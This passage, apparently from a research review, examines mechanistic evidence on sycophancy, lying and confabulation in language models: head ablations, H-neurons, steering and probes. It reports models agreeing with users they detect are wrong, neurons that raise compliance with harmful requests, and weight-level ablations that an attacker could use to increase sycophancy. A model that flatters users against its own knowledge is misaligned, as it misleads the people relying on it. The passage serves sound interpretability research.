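Pandey ablated the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B by setting their output to zero. The model then agreed with users who were wrong 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its factual accuracy barely changed, going from 69% to 70%.

Switching these heads off made the model agree far more, so in the intact model they were reducing deference. Had they been a source of dishonesty, the model would have agreed less. In this case, sycophancy and the true/false contrast share the detection of error. Someone hoping to make Gemma-2-2B more honest should leave these heads intact, and Pandey warns that an attacker with access to the weights could switch them off on purpose.

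The accuracy figure rules out the explanation that the model agreed because it had lost factual knowledge. Pandey also tested whether switching off other heads with equally large output weights would have the same effect. Switching off the 13 shared heads moved the balance between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91 units on the model's own scoring scale, while switching off 13 of these other heads moved it by 0.61. The gap was much narrower in Mistral-7B, at 0.45 against 0.31.

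Pandey draws the stronger conclusion that when these models are sycophantic, they "register the error and agree anyway". This requires the error signal to be present when the model agrees with a wrong user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of wrong users, so an average over all the wrong-user prompts mostly reflects cases in which it corrected the user. The average signal could therefore be strong even if the signal is weak or absent in the sycophantic cases.

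Qwen3-8B provides a better test because it agreed with every wrong user in Pandey's held-out set. Pandey trained a probe on this model's activations to separate wrong users from right ones, then applied it without further training to true and false statements. It reached an AUROC of 0.85. The same test gave 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-8B's activations thus carried information about falsehood even though the model nearly always agreed. But the model may not use that information, and may just tend to answer "yes".

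### Why the sign of the effect changes

Other ablations in the paper went the opposite way:

| Model | Intervention | Effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared heads set to zero | Rose from 28% to 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Shared heads set to zero | Fell by 61 points from 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Direction ablated | Rose by 10.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | True/false direction ablated | Fell by 14% |

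Pandey attributes the sign of the change to the balance each model starts from. Qwen3-8B already agreed every time, so its agreement rate could only fall.

The geometry of ablation suggests why the balance matters. When Pandey converted the shared direction into words, one end in Gemma favoured words such as "none" and "nothing" and the other favoured "yep" and "agreed". The direction therefore runs from rejection to endorsement, and ablation sets a model's position on it to zero. If positive numbers favour rejection, a model might sit at 3 when the user is wrong and at −1 when the user is right. Ablation would then move its position for a wrong user from 3 to 0, towards agreement. A second model might sit at −1 when the user is wrong and at −5 when the user is right, so ablation would move its position for a wrong user from −1 to 0, towards rejection. Both models would lose the same 4-unit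 separation between wrong and right users, but the first would become more sycophantic and the second less.

The 14% fall in sycophancy for Mistral-7B may also measure something other than how often the model agrees with users. Pandey reports the effects on lying in that test as changes in a "lying gap". If the sycophancy figure is also a gap, the fall would mean that the model's responses to wrong users and right ones differed less. This would be expected of a model that had lost part of an error signal, and it could happen without the model agreeing less often.

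In a further experiment, Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads returned agreement with wrong users to its normal rate of about a third. In Phi-4, restoring one head out of 1,600 raised agreement from its normal rate of 1% to 41%. The heads' effect therefore depends on the rest of the network, since heads that hold agreement down in a working Gemma-2-2B can produce it when nearly all the others are off. Pandey takes this as proof that the heads are sufficient for sycophancy. But a model with only one or two working heads is so badly damaged that its "yes" may have little to do with deferring to a user.

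### Opinions that have no right answer

If the shared heads detect factual error, they should contribute less when a user states an opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. Pandey tested contested claims like this in five models. Some of the same heads ranked near the top, but the direction they wrote was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. By comparison, the cosines between factual sycophancy and the true/false contrast, averaged over the top 20 heads, were between 0.43 and 0.81 in six models.

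The head overlap across all three tasks was between 51 and 1,755 times chance, but these ratios again make the overlap sound larger than it is. In Gemma-2-2B, three unrelated lists of 15 heads out of 208 would share only 0.08 heads on average, so 51 times chance is four heads. Switching off the shared heads had little effect on how much the models agreed with opinions. Gemma-2-2B became slightly more inclined to agree, Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 points less often, and the change in Llama-3.1-70B was too small to distinguish from zero.

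These models, then, use some of the same components when agreeing about pizza and when agreeing about geography, but the components carry different information in each case. This is hard to reconcile with Panickssery's finding that a vector built from political opinions changed answers on TruthfulQA. However, the two studies used different models, and Panickssery compared agreement with disagreement, while Pandey compared factual prompts in which the user was wrong with ones in which the user was right.

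*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* removes that difference by defining its directions by what the model did. In its conversations, a user pushes back after the assistant has corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the paper computes its vectors by comparing replies that gave in with replies that held firm. The factual and opinion vectors had a cosine of −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.84 in Gemma-3-12B. The steering results were consistent with these cosines. In Gemma, each vector changed the other kind of sycophancy about as well as its own. In Llama, the opinion vector's effect on its own behaviour spanned 59 points, but transfer between the two kinds was much weaker. The separation that Pandey found therefore exists in some models but not in at least one other.

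### Sufficient but not necessary at 70 billion parameters

In Mistral-7B, the shared heads passed two causal tests. Copying their activations from a prompt with the correct answer into one with the wrong answer restored 19.4% of the difference in the model's output, compared with 1.0% for random heads. Replacing their outputs with averages also had a clear effect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the shared heads passed only the copying test, restoring about 13%. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with averages changed sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a margin of error from −10 to +17, and random heads had a similar effect.

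Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy. Those 57 heads are about 1% of the model's total, and others could carry the same signal when the 57 are averaged. Ablating the direction removes the signal wherever it appears, which would explain why ablation worked in Llama-3.1-70B when averaging the heads did not. The averaging test is less informative for Llama-3.3-70B because that model agreed with wrong users only 3.5% of the time before any heads were averaged.

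Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a similar asymmetry in *Gotta Catch them all*. They tested Gemma-2 with personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change that the persona caused, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a run with the persona changed the output by less than 7%. They also attribute this to redundancy.

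Redundancy is plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from the possibility that an activation copied from another run changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The intervention would then change the behaviour without showing what usually causes it. For the largest models, the evidence doesn't prove that these particular heads control deference.

### When the wrong answer wins

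The word "override" implies that the model first reaches the right answer and then replaces it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found something close to this in models given examples with wrong answers. They used the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers into predictions. At early layers, the models behaved similarly whether the examples were right or wrong. After a "critical layer", the models given wrong examples became less and less accurate. Halawi and colleagues traced part of this decline to late attention heads that copied false information from the examples, and disabling those heads reduced the decline.

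Pandey looked for the same sequence in sycophancy. At each layer, Pandey took the average logit-lens score on prompts where the model went on to correct the user and subtracted the average on prompts where it went on to agree. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the last layer. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 in layer 30 of 32 and fell to 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the last layer.

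Pandey interprets the peaks in the smaller models as a correct answer that later layers override. But a difference between two groups doesn't show either group's average score. Suppose positive scores favour the truth and the difference is 20. If the averages were 25 and 5, the model leaned towards the truth even when it later agreed with the user, which would involve an override. If they were 12 and −8, the model was already leaning towards the user's mistake in the cases where it later agreed, so there was no override.

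Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, followed the right and wrong answers separately. They gave seven models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and added a user's belief in a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and scored each option at each layer:

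decision score = (option's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The top-ranked option scores 1 and the bottom-ranked option scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. The right answer moved ahead in the later layers when the user gave no opinion. When the user did give one, the user's answer began to gain between layers 16 and 19 and dominated from about layer 19.

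Wang and colleagues' curves show that when the user had stated an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The network contains the knowledge, because the same model answers correctly when asked without the opinion. The opinion stops the preference from forming, rather than reversing it after it has formed. This differs slightly from the override of learned knowledge that the paper describes in its title and text.

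The researchers also copied activations between runs. Inserting an activation from a neutral prompt into a prompt with an opinion reduced sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the activation is already close to being the answer. The result confirms that late activations determine the model's output, which would be true on almost any account, but it is little evidence of how the preference arose.

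### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, examined an earlier stage of the models' processing. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and analysed only sycophantic cases, in which a model answered a question correctly on its own but wrongly after the user named a wrong option.

A third prompt, with no opinion and with the letters of two options swapped, helped separate the effect of an opinion from ordinary answer selection. If Canberra moves from D to B, a model that understands the question changes its answer from D to B. Patching from the original prompt into the swapped one therefore shows where the model selects an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that patch had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large one from there on. Patching from the original prompt into the one with an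 opinion began to restore the right answer earlier, at about layer 12, so the opinion had reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model selected an answer.

A small group of early heads in Llama-3.1-8B carried the signal there. Their outputs strongly encoded the user's answer but did not strongly encode the correct one. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy. Eight of the top 10 heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for instance as the lightest and most abundant element, so the heads were not just copying a letter from the prompt. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

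Chen and colleagues argue that Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion", because Pandey found them by contrasting right opinions with wrong ones. The ablations support this reading, since removing Chen's opinion heads made models less sycophantic, while removing Pandey's heads made Gemma-2-2B more sycophantic. Both results make sense if a signal for what the user thinks and a signal that the user is mistaken compete to determine the final answer.

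The two groups also set different tasks. Pandey's user asks whether a proposed answer is correct, so the model only has to detect that "Sydney" is wrong. Chen's and Wang's models have to select "Canberra" from a list. A model could detect that "Sydney" does not fit the question without ever representing "Canberra" strongly. An error signal can therefore occur even when the right answer has no early lead, and it does not show that the model had the right answer available and suppressed it.

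The results were closer to an override when the user expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative. Only 4 of the top 10 early heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same as before. Several heads that mattered only under this kind of pressure strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues concluded that these heads suppress it. But the original answer was already in the conversation, so the heads could have encoded it from there without representing it as true. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which also studied expressions of doubt, found only limited overlap between its sycophancy direction and earlier truthfulness directions.

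### Deferring to the user or updating on a claim

A more basic objection is that sycophantic models may not detect the user's error at all. A user's statement is evidence, though usually weak, and a model that gives it too much weight makes a mistake without overriding anything. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this reading in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with experiments on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna.

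One study added support for a wrong option to questions the models could answer and varied the stated source of that support. All four models moved further towards the wrong option when a textbook, an expert or a lookup tool endorsed it than when the user did. The effect grew with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options and the model changed its answer, it sided with the professor more often. A model seeking only to please the user should have sided with the user more often. The user still had some special influence, since an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a friend the user had asked.

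The smaller and older models that Wang and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to authority. Their rate of agreement changed by no more than 4.4 points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. But those users were describing their own expertise, while most of the sources in the newer study were outside the conversation.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed for the user's benefit. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. A wrong suggestion from the user had about the same effect either way. Comprehension questions and a separate points game confirmed that the models understood who would see the reply and could use that information. If the models had recognised the user's error and agreed out of deference,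 they should have given more correct answers in private. But training could have made agreement a habit that no longer depends on an audience, so the result weakens the override account without refuting it.

The evidence from inside models comes from Shapira and colleagues, who set to zero the 1,000 individual weights in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell and general ability stayed about the same, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the corrections were right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated it with new examples of sycophancy. This suggests that sycophantic updating and updating on reliable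 sources share a substantial part of their mechanism, though each also has parts of its own.

This does not contradict Pandey's ablation in Gemma-2-2B. A network can contain both heads that detect a false claim and weights that give claims in the prompt too much influence, and it will be sycophantic whenever the second effect is stronger. The two accounts differ on what the model represents when it answers. The answer meets the definition of a lie if the model still represents "Sydney" as false while agreeing with the user. If the user's remark has changed the model's estimate, the answer is an honest mistake, and lying and sycophancy share less than a common error detector would suggest. Pandey reports that further training can cut sycophancy sharply while leaving the shared heads in place, but this does not help decide between the accounts, because heads that respond to false claims would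 probably survive such training on either one.

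## The view that a tendency to comply links confabulation and sycophancy

The error-detection account leaves confabulation mostly unexplained. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for both confabulation and sycophancy. A model that doesn't have the answer still names a city when a user asks for the capital of Australia, because the user asked for one. A model says yes when a user asks "It's Sydney, isn't it?" because the user seems to expect it. In both cases the model satisfies the user's request instead of answering accurately. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance and trace it to a small set of feed-forward neurons, which they call H-neurons (short for "hallucination-associated neurons").

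### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. They kept a question only if the model was right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and excluded questions to which it replied "I don't know". This gave them 1,000 examples of each kind. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each answer that stated the fact, such as "Sydney" in "The capital is Sydney".

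Next they measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote those words. The measure, called CETT, compares the length of the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream with the length of everything the layer's neurons add together:

CETT(neuron *j*, token *t*) = ‖vector added by *j* at *t*‖ / ‖sum of the vectors added by all neurons in the layer at *t*‖

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.6 and the layer's total has length 30, the ratio is 0.02. The ratio measures only size, so a neuron that pushes towards an answer can have the same ratio as one that pushes against it.

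A classifier then learned a weight for every neuron. It was trained to distinguish the fact-stating words of wrong answers from all other words, including the fact-stating words of right answers and the filler words in both. Training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty, λ × (sum of the absolute weights), which drives most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those left with a positive weight. Gemma-3-4B has about 35 of them among its 348,160 neurons.

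The value of λ controls how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues chose it to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The procedure therefore favours neurons that can be suppressed without the model losing its knowledge. If the H-neurons turn out not to store facts, that is partly a result of this choice.

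### How well they predict errors

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new answers to TriviaQA, general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about invented entities, such as who makes a nonexistent medicine. The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

| Model | H-neurons, share of all neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
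|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
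| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons did better than random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and they also predicted errors in the base versions of the models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented medicines, where the classifier did worse than random neurons. These questions are the clearest test of confabulation in the set, because any confident answer to them has to be made up. However, that model's list has only about nine neurons and may have missed the relevant ones.

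### Scaling the neurons

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples their output. They measured four outcomes:

- On FalseQA, whose questions rest on a mistake, how often the model answered without correcting it. One example involves the feathers of cats.
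- On FaithEval, which supplies a passage containing false information, how often the model answered from the passage.
- When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", how often the model switched to a wrong one.
- How often the model complied with harmful requests.

All four rates generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and 2.40 in the three larger ones (24 to 70 billion). If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

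Compliance did not always rise steadily with the scaling factor. Some models complied less with false premises and harmful requests at intermediate factors. As the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B first abandoned more correct answers, then fewer. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes activations outside their normal range. They conclude that turning the neurons up or down is not enough on its own to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

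An independent replication on Gemma-3-4B, published online as *Current results*, found 38 H-neurons. Acceptance of false premises rose by 1.62 points for each unit increase in the scaling of these neurons. Tripling their strength from the normal setting raised reliance on misleading passages by 4.5 points, while scaling 38 random neurons had almost no effect. The increase came from only 138 of the 1,000 passage questions, since the model gave the same kind of answer to the rest at every strength.

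The result for harmful requests depended on the grading scheme. Compliance rose by 2.30 points per unit under one scheme and by 0.46 under another, which was not distinguishable from zero. According to *Progress*, an earlier report from the same project, the apparent rise came from cutting answers off at 256 tokens, the limit Gao and colleagues used. The replication included no test in which a user doubts a correct answer, so it neither confirms nor refutes the effect on sycophancy.

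### Compliance or low confidence

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons carry a general disposition to comply, and do not just encode factual errors. This conclusion comes from the scaling experiments, because the examples used to find the neurons don't contrast compliance with refusal. The model answered the question in both groups of examples, which differ in whether the answer was right.

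The neurons could therefore reflect low confidence or an unfamiliar topic. Amplifying such a signal might make the model rely less on its own knowledge and more on the prompt. It would then accept false premises and misleading passages, and change its answers when a user expressed doubt, without any tendency to please. The replication in Gemma-3-4B is consistent with this explanation, since 18 of the 38 neurons were in the first 11 of 34 layers. The project's author reads this as a sign of early cues about confidence or familiarity. Low confidence is a less natural explanation for compliance with harmful requests, because the model's reason to refuse them has little to do with whether it knows the answer.

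The wording of one prompt is also evidence against simple obedience. In the test where reliance on misleading passages rose by 4.5 points, the prompt instructed Gemma-3-4B to use its own knowledge whenever the passage conflicted with established facts. Amplifying the neurons therefore made the model less obedient to an explicit instruction. A stronger tendency to accept whatever text the prompt contains as true would fit this result better, and it resembles the updating on claims that Shapira and colleagues found in sycophantic models.

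The false-premise test has the same problem as the question about rainbows and dreams, since a model that describes cats' feathers is both making up facts and going along with the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls such answers "premise endorsement" and counts them as sycophancy. A change in how often they occur can't show that one mechanism produces both behaviours. Of the four tests, only the one with the doubting user clearly measures sycophancy.

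Other neurons appear to work in the opposite direction. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified ten "sycophancy neurons" in Qwen3-4B and doubled their activations. The model then corrected 72% of 50 new false premises, up from 44%, and its score on 200 TruthfulQA questions rose from 49% to 63%. Like Pandey's attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, these neurons seem to suppress deference. The gain on TruthfulQA links deference with common misconceptions, as Panickssery's steering experiments did, but provides little evidence about facts that a model never learned.

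### What over-compliance predicts about lying

Gao and colleagues did not test lying, but their account also applies to instructed lying, since an instruction to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia is a request. Amplifying the H-neurons should make a model more likely to tell the lie, and suppressing them should make it more likely to refuse or answer "Canberra".

The prediction for uninstructed lying is unclear. The customer who asks the tour-selling assistant about Canberra wants a true answer, while the assistant's operator presumably wants a sale, so a general tendency to comply could push the model either way. A single honesty direction should affect instructed and uninstructed lies in the same way. Scaling the H-neurons in both settings would therefore help distinguish the two views.

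Even a strong effect on instructed lying would need to be compared with the effect on harmless instructions, such as a request to answer in rhyme. If suppressing the neurons also made the model less likely to follow those, the effect would reflect obedience in general rather than lying. A related test would be to tell the model to reply "I don't know" unless it is certain. Amplifying the neurons should produce more such replies if they promote compliance, and fewer if they promote answering.

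### The missing effect on confabulation

An intervention derived from confabulation should at least change confabulation. None of Gao's four outcomes measures made-up answers to ordinary questions, although the false-premise test comes close. Two later studies looked for an effect on such answers.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the scaling with Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions in each of six domains. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06, neither of which was statistically significant. They concluded that the neurons mark hallucination but don't control it, at least when so few are scaled.

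Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim in Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B, a medical version of the same model. They adapted the original method and found that the neurons again predicted errors, with an AUROC in Gemma-3-4B of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. They then scaled the neurons while the models answered 500 questions. The table shows the share of correct answers.

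| Model and questions | Normal | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random-neuron baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues take the drop in accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472 as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, since it was statistically significant and larger than the drop from suppressing random neurons. But the two drops differed by only one percentage point, and suppressing neurons that cause false answers would ideally have raised accuracy, or at least not lowered it.

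A small loss of accuracy is consistent with the over-compliance account, because a less compliant model might stop guessing, and some of its guesses would have been right. The marking scheme counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score is the same whether the model has started to say "I don't know" or has lost the fact. Counting refusals separately would show which had happened. Cavus and colleagues also didn't test whether the intervention damaged general ability, which they call the most important follow-up.

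### Why a short list is not a location

The small number of H-neurons does not show that hallucination is confined to them. The selection method would produce a short list even if the signal were spread over thousands of neurons, provided that the activations of many of them rose and fell together.

Suppose neurons A and B are always equally active, and the classifier predicts best when their weights add up to 2. It can give A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0, do the reverse, or give each a weight of 1. All three options produce the same predictions and the same penalty on absolute weights, which is 2. A tiny difference in the data can therefore put A on the list and leave B off, although B carries the same information. But B may be the only one that affects the answer, or both may affect it, in which case B still produces the behaviour when A is switched off. A penalty on squared weights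 would avoid the arbitrary choice, because it would be 4 if one neuron had all the weight and 2 if they shared it equally.

Cavus and colleagues found every sign of this problem in Gemma-3-4B. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron. The lists also changed when they refitted the classifier to resampled data. For TriviaQA, the average overlap, measured as the neurons on both lists divided by the neurons on either, was 0.47, or about six shared neurons for two lists of ten. A penalty on squared weights gave a very different ranking, with at most a quarter of the original neurons near the top.

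The replication on the same model found a similar result for a single neuron. The neuron with the largest weight, 1.65 times the next largest, was selected at only three of nine penalty strengths, and removing it had little effect.

The lists also varied by dataset. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none, so no neuron appeared on all three lists. Four is still far more than the near-zero overlap expected by chance among 348,160 neurons.

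A lack of shared neurons doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate either. The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected using the two datasets were entirely different. Both sets of neurons are probably samples of the same larger pattern of activity. Cavus and colleagues therefore argue that detection and localisation need separate evidence.

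Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and they concluded that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But their domains included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and spotting vulnerable code. A wrong label on a financial headline is hardly a made-up fact. The poor transfer may show that errors in different tasks have different causes, but it leaves open whether confabulated facts share a cause.

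### Attention heads that carry a persona

Separate evidence for a link between sycophancy and hallucination comes from attention heads. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied six traits: sycophancy, hallucination, evil, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they call "loser". For each trait, they used system prompts that told the model to show it and others that told it not to, then took the average difference in activations. They scored each head by how far its own contribution pointed in the same direction as that of the whole attention layer:

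score of head *i* = (vector contributed by head *i*) · (vector for the whole layer)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in layer 14, which Izawa and colleagues call "style modulation heads", had the highest scores for all six traits. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads in layer 20 also ranked highest for every trait, but steering towards hallucination worked best with three other heads, in layer 19. Sycophancy and hallucination therefore share their main steering site in Llama but not in Qwen.

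The same heads in Llama also carry humour and passion, so the overlap is not specific to untruth. A head can also write a different vector for each trait, as Pandey's heads did for facts and opinions. Izawa and colleagues steered each trait with its own vector, so their results do not show whether the hallucination vector would make a model more sycophantic. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the high-scoring heads in three layers sharply reduced the traits, with little change in knowledge or coherence. The system prompts had asked for those traits, so the heads may help the model adopt whatever persona it is given.

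The definition of hallucination strengthens this suspicion. Izawa and colleagues define it as making up facts "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative" when the model is uncertain. This definition includes a concern with how the answer will look to the user, which makes hallucination more like sycophancy before the experiment begins. One of the system prompts also tells the model to make up a plausible answer instead of admitting uncertainty, so the fabrication is a response to an instruction. The wrong TriviaQA answers behind the H-neurons came from ordinary questions, with no instruction to invent anything.

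## The view that each behaviour has its own mechanism

In contrast to the three views above, this view is that lying, sycophancy and confabulation each have their own mechanism, and that "sycophancy" covers several separate behaviours. If so, developers would have to measure and treat each behaviour separately. The best evidence comes from interventions that change one behaviour without changing another.

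A single result of this kind is weak evidence, because the behaviour that didn't change may just be harder to change. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when a brain injury affects one ability and spares another, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost the first ability and kept the second, and another patient shows the reverse. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn) applies this standard to language models. Meeting the standard requires two rows of the intervention grid. For example, one intervention must change lying but not sycophancy, and another must change sycophancy but not lying.

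### Knowing the right answer and keeping it

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues came close to a double dissociation between truthfulness and sycophancy in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged each answer with a polite doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Without steering, Gemma was right both times on 31% of questions, abandoned a right answer on 21%, corrected a wrong answer on 11% and stayed wrong on 36%. Its sycophancy rate, the share of correct first answers it abandoned, was 40.7%.

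They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. A probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering along its direction did not reduce sycophancy. Steering a few attention heads, each along its own probe's direction, worked better.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B: first / second answer correct | Gemma-3-4B: sycophancy rate | Llama-3.2-3B: first / second answer correct | Llama-3.2-3B: sycophancy rate |
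|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 / 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 / 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 62.8 / 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 / 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 50.0 / 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 / 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Sycophancy direction, residual stream | 51.8 / 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 / 39.0 | 44.2 |
| Sycophancy direction, attention heads | 54.8 / 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 / 49.3 | 25.0 |

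The system prompt told the models to be truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements. It raised the accuracy of Gemma's first answers by ten points but did not change the model's sycophancy rate, so even without steering, accuracy can change when sycophancy does not.

Genadi and colleagues then steered Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier research that aimed to improve accuracy on single questions. Gemma's first and second answers both became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before. Steering along the sycophancy direction made Gemma abandon correct answers less often, with little effect on its first answers. The researchers concluded that different mechanisms govern truthfulness and resistance to pressure.

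One of the two directions points towards true answers and the other towards giving in, so a single shared mechanism would give a cosine near −1 and two unrelated ones would give about 0. The mean cosine across the heads was −0.22, which is much closer to 0. But a shared mechanism would also give a negative cosine, and about a third of the most predictive heads were the same for both directions.

The sample was also small. The reported percentages match a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. On that basis, steering the heads cut the number of abandoned answers in Llama from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, a large effect, but in Gemma only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Gemma's second answers improved at least as much because it corrected more of its mistakes (from 19 of 78 to 29 of 74) as because it abandoned fewer answers. In Llama, corrections hardly changed.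 On another split of the questions, the sycophancy direction raised the accuracy of Gemma's first answers from 45.1% to 51.2%, before any user had challenged them.

In Llama, the sycophancy direction seems to affect only whether the model holds firm, but in Gemma it seems to improve accuracy too. Genadi and colleagues tested the truthfulness direction only in Gemma, so the double dissociation depends on the model in which the sycophancy direction looks less specific.

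The two directions also came from different situations. The heads that best predicted sycophancy attended most to the later part of the conversation, where the user expresses doubt and the model starts to apologise. The other direction was built from single questions, which contain no such doubt. The experiment may therefore distinguish having the right answer from reacting to a challenge, which would leave open how either relates to lying.

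A direction can also seem to predict a behaviour only because it was tested on the data used to find it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct trivia answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which switched to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. In a pilot with 52 Qwen conversations, a direction for giving in distinguished conversations where the model switched from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to find the direction. On held-out questions, the AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. With more data it reached only 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, while the same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all with an AUROC of 1.00.

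Aamir and Bin Adil read the residual stream just before the second answer began, so their result does not conflict with successful steering of attention heads in larger models. But it is a reason to be cautious about the probe that was 99.6% accurate. If that probe had access to the model's reply, it could have reached that accuracy by detecting phrases like "You are absolutely right".

### Switching off lies without switching off knowledge

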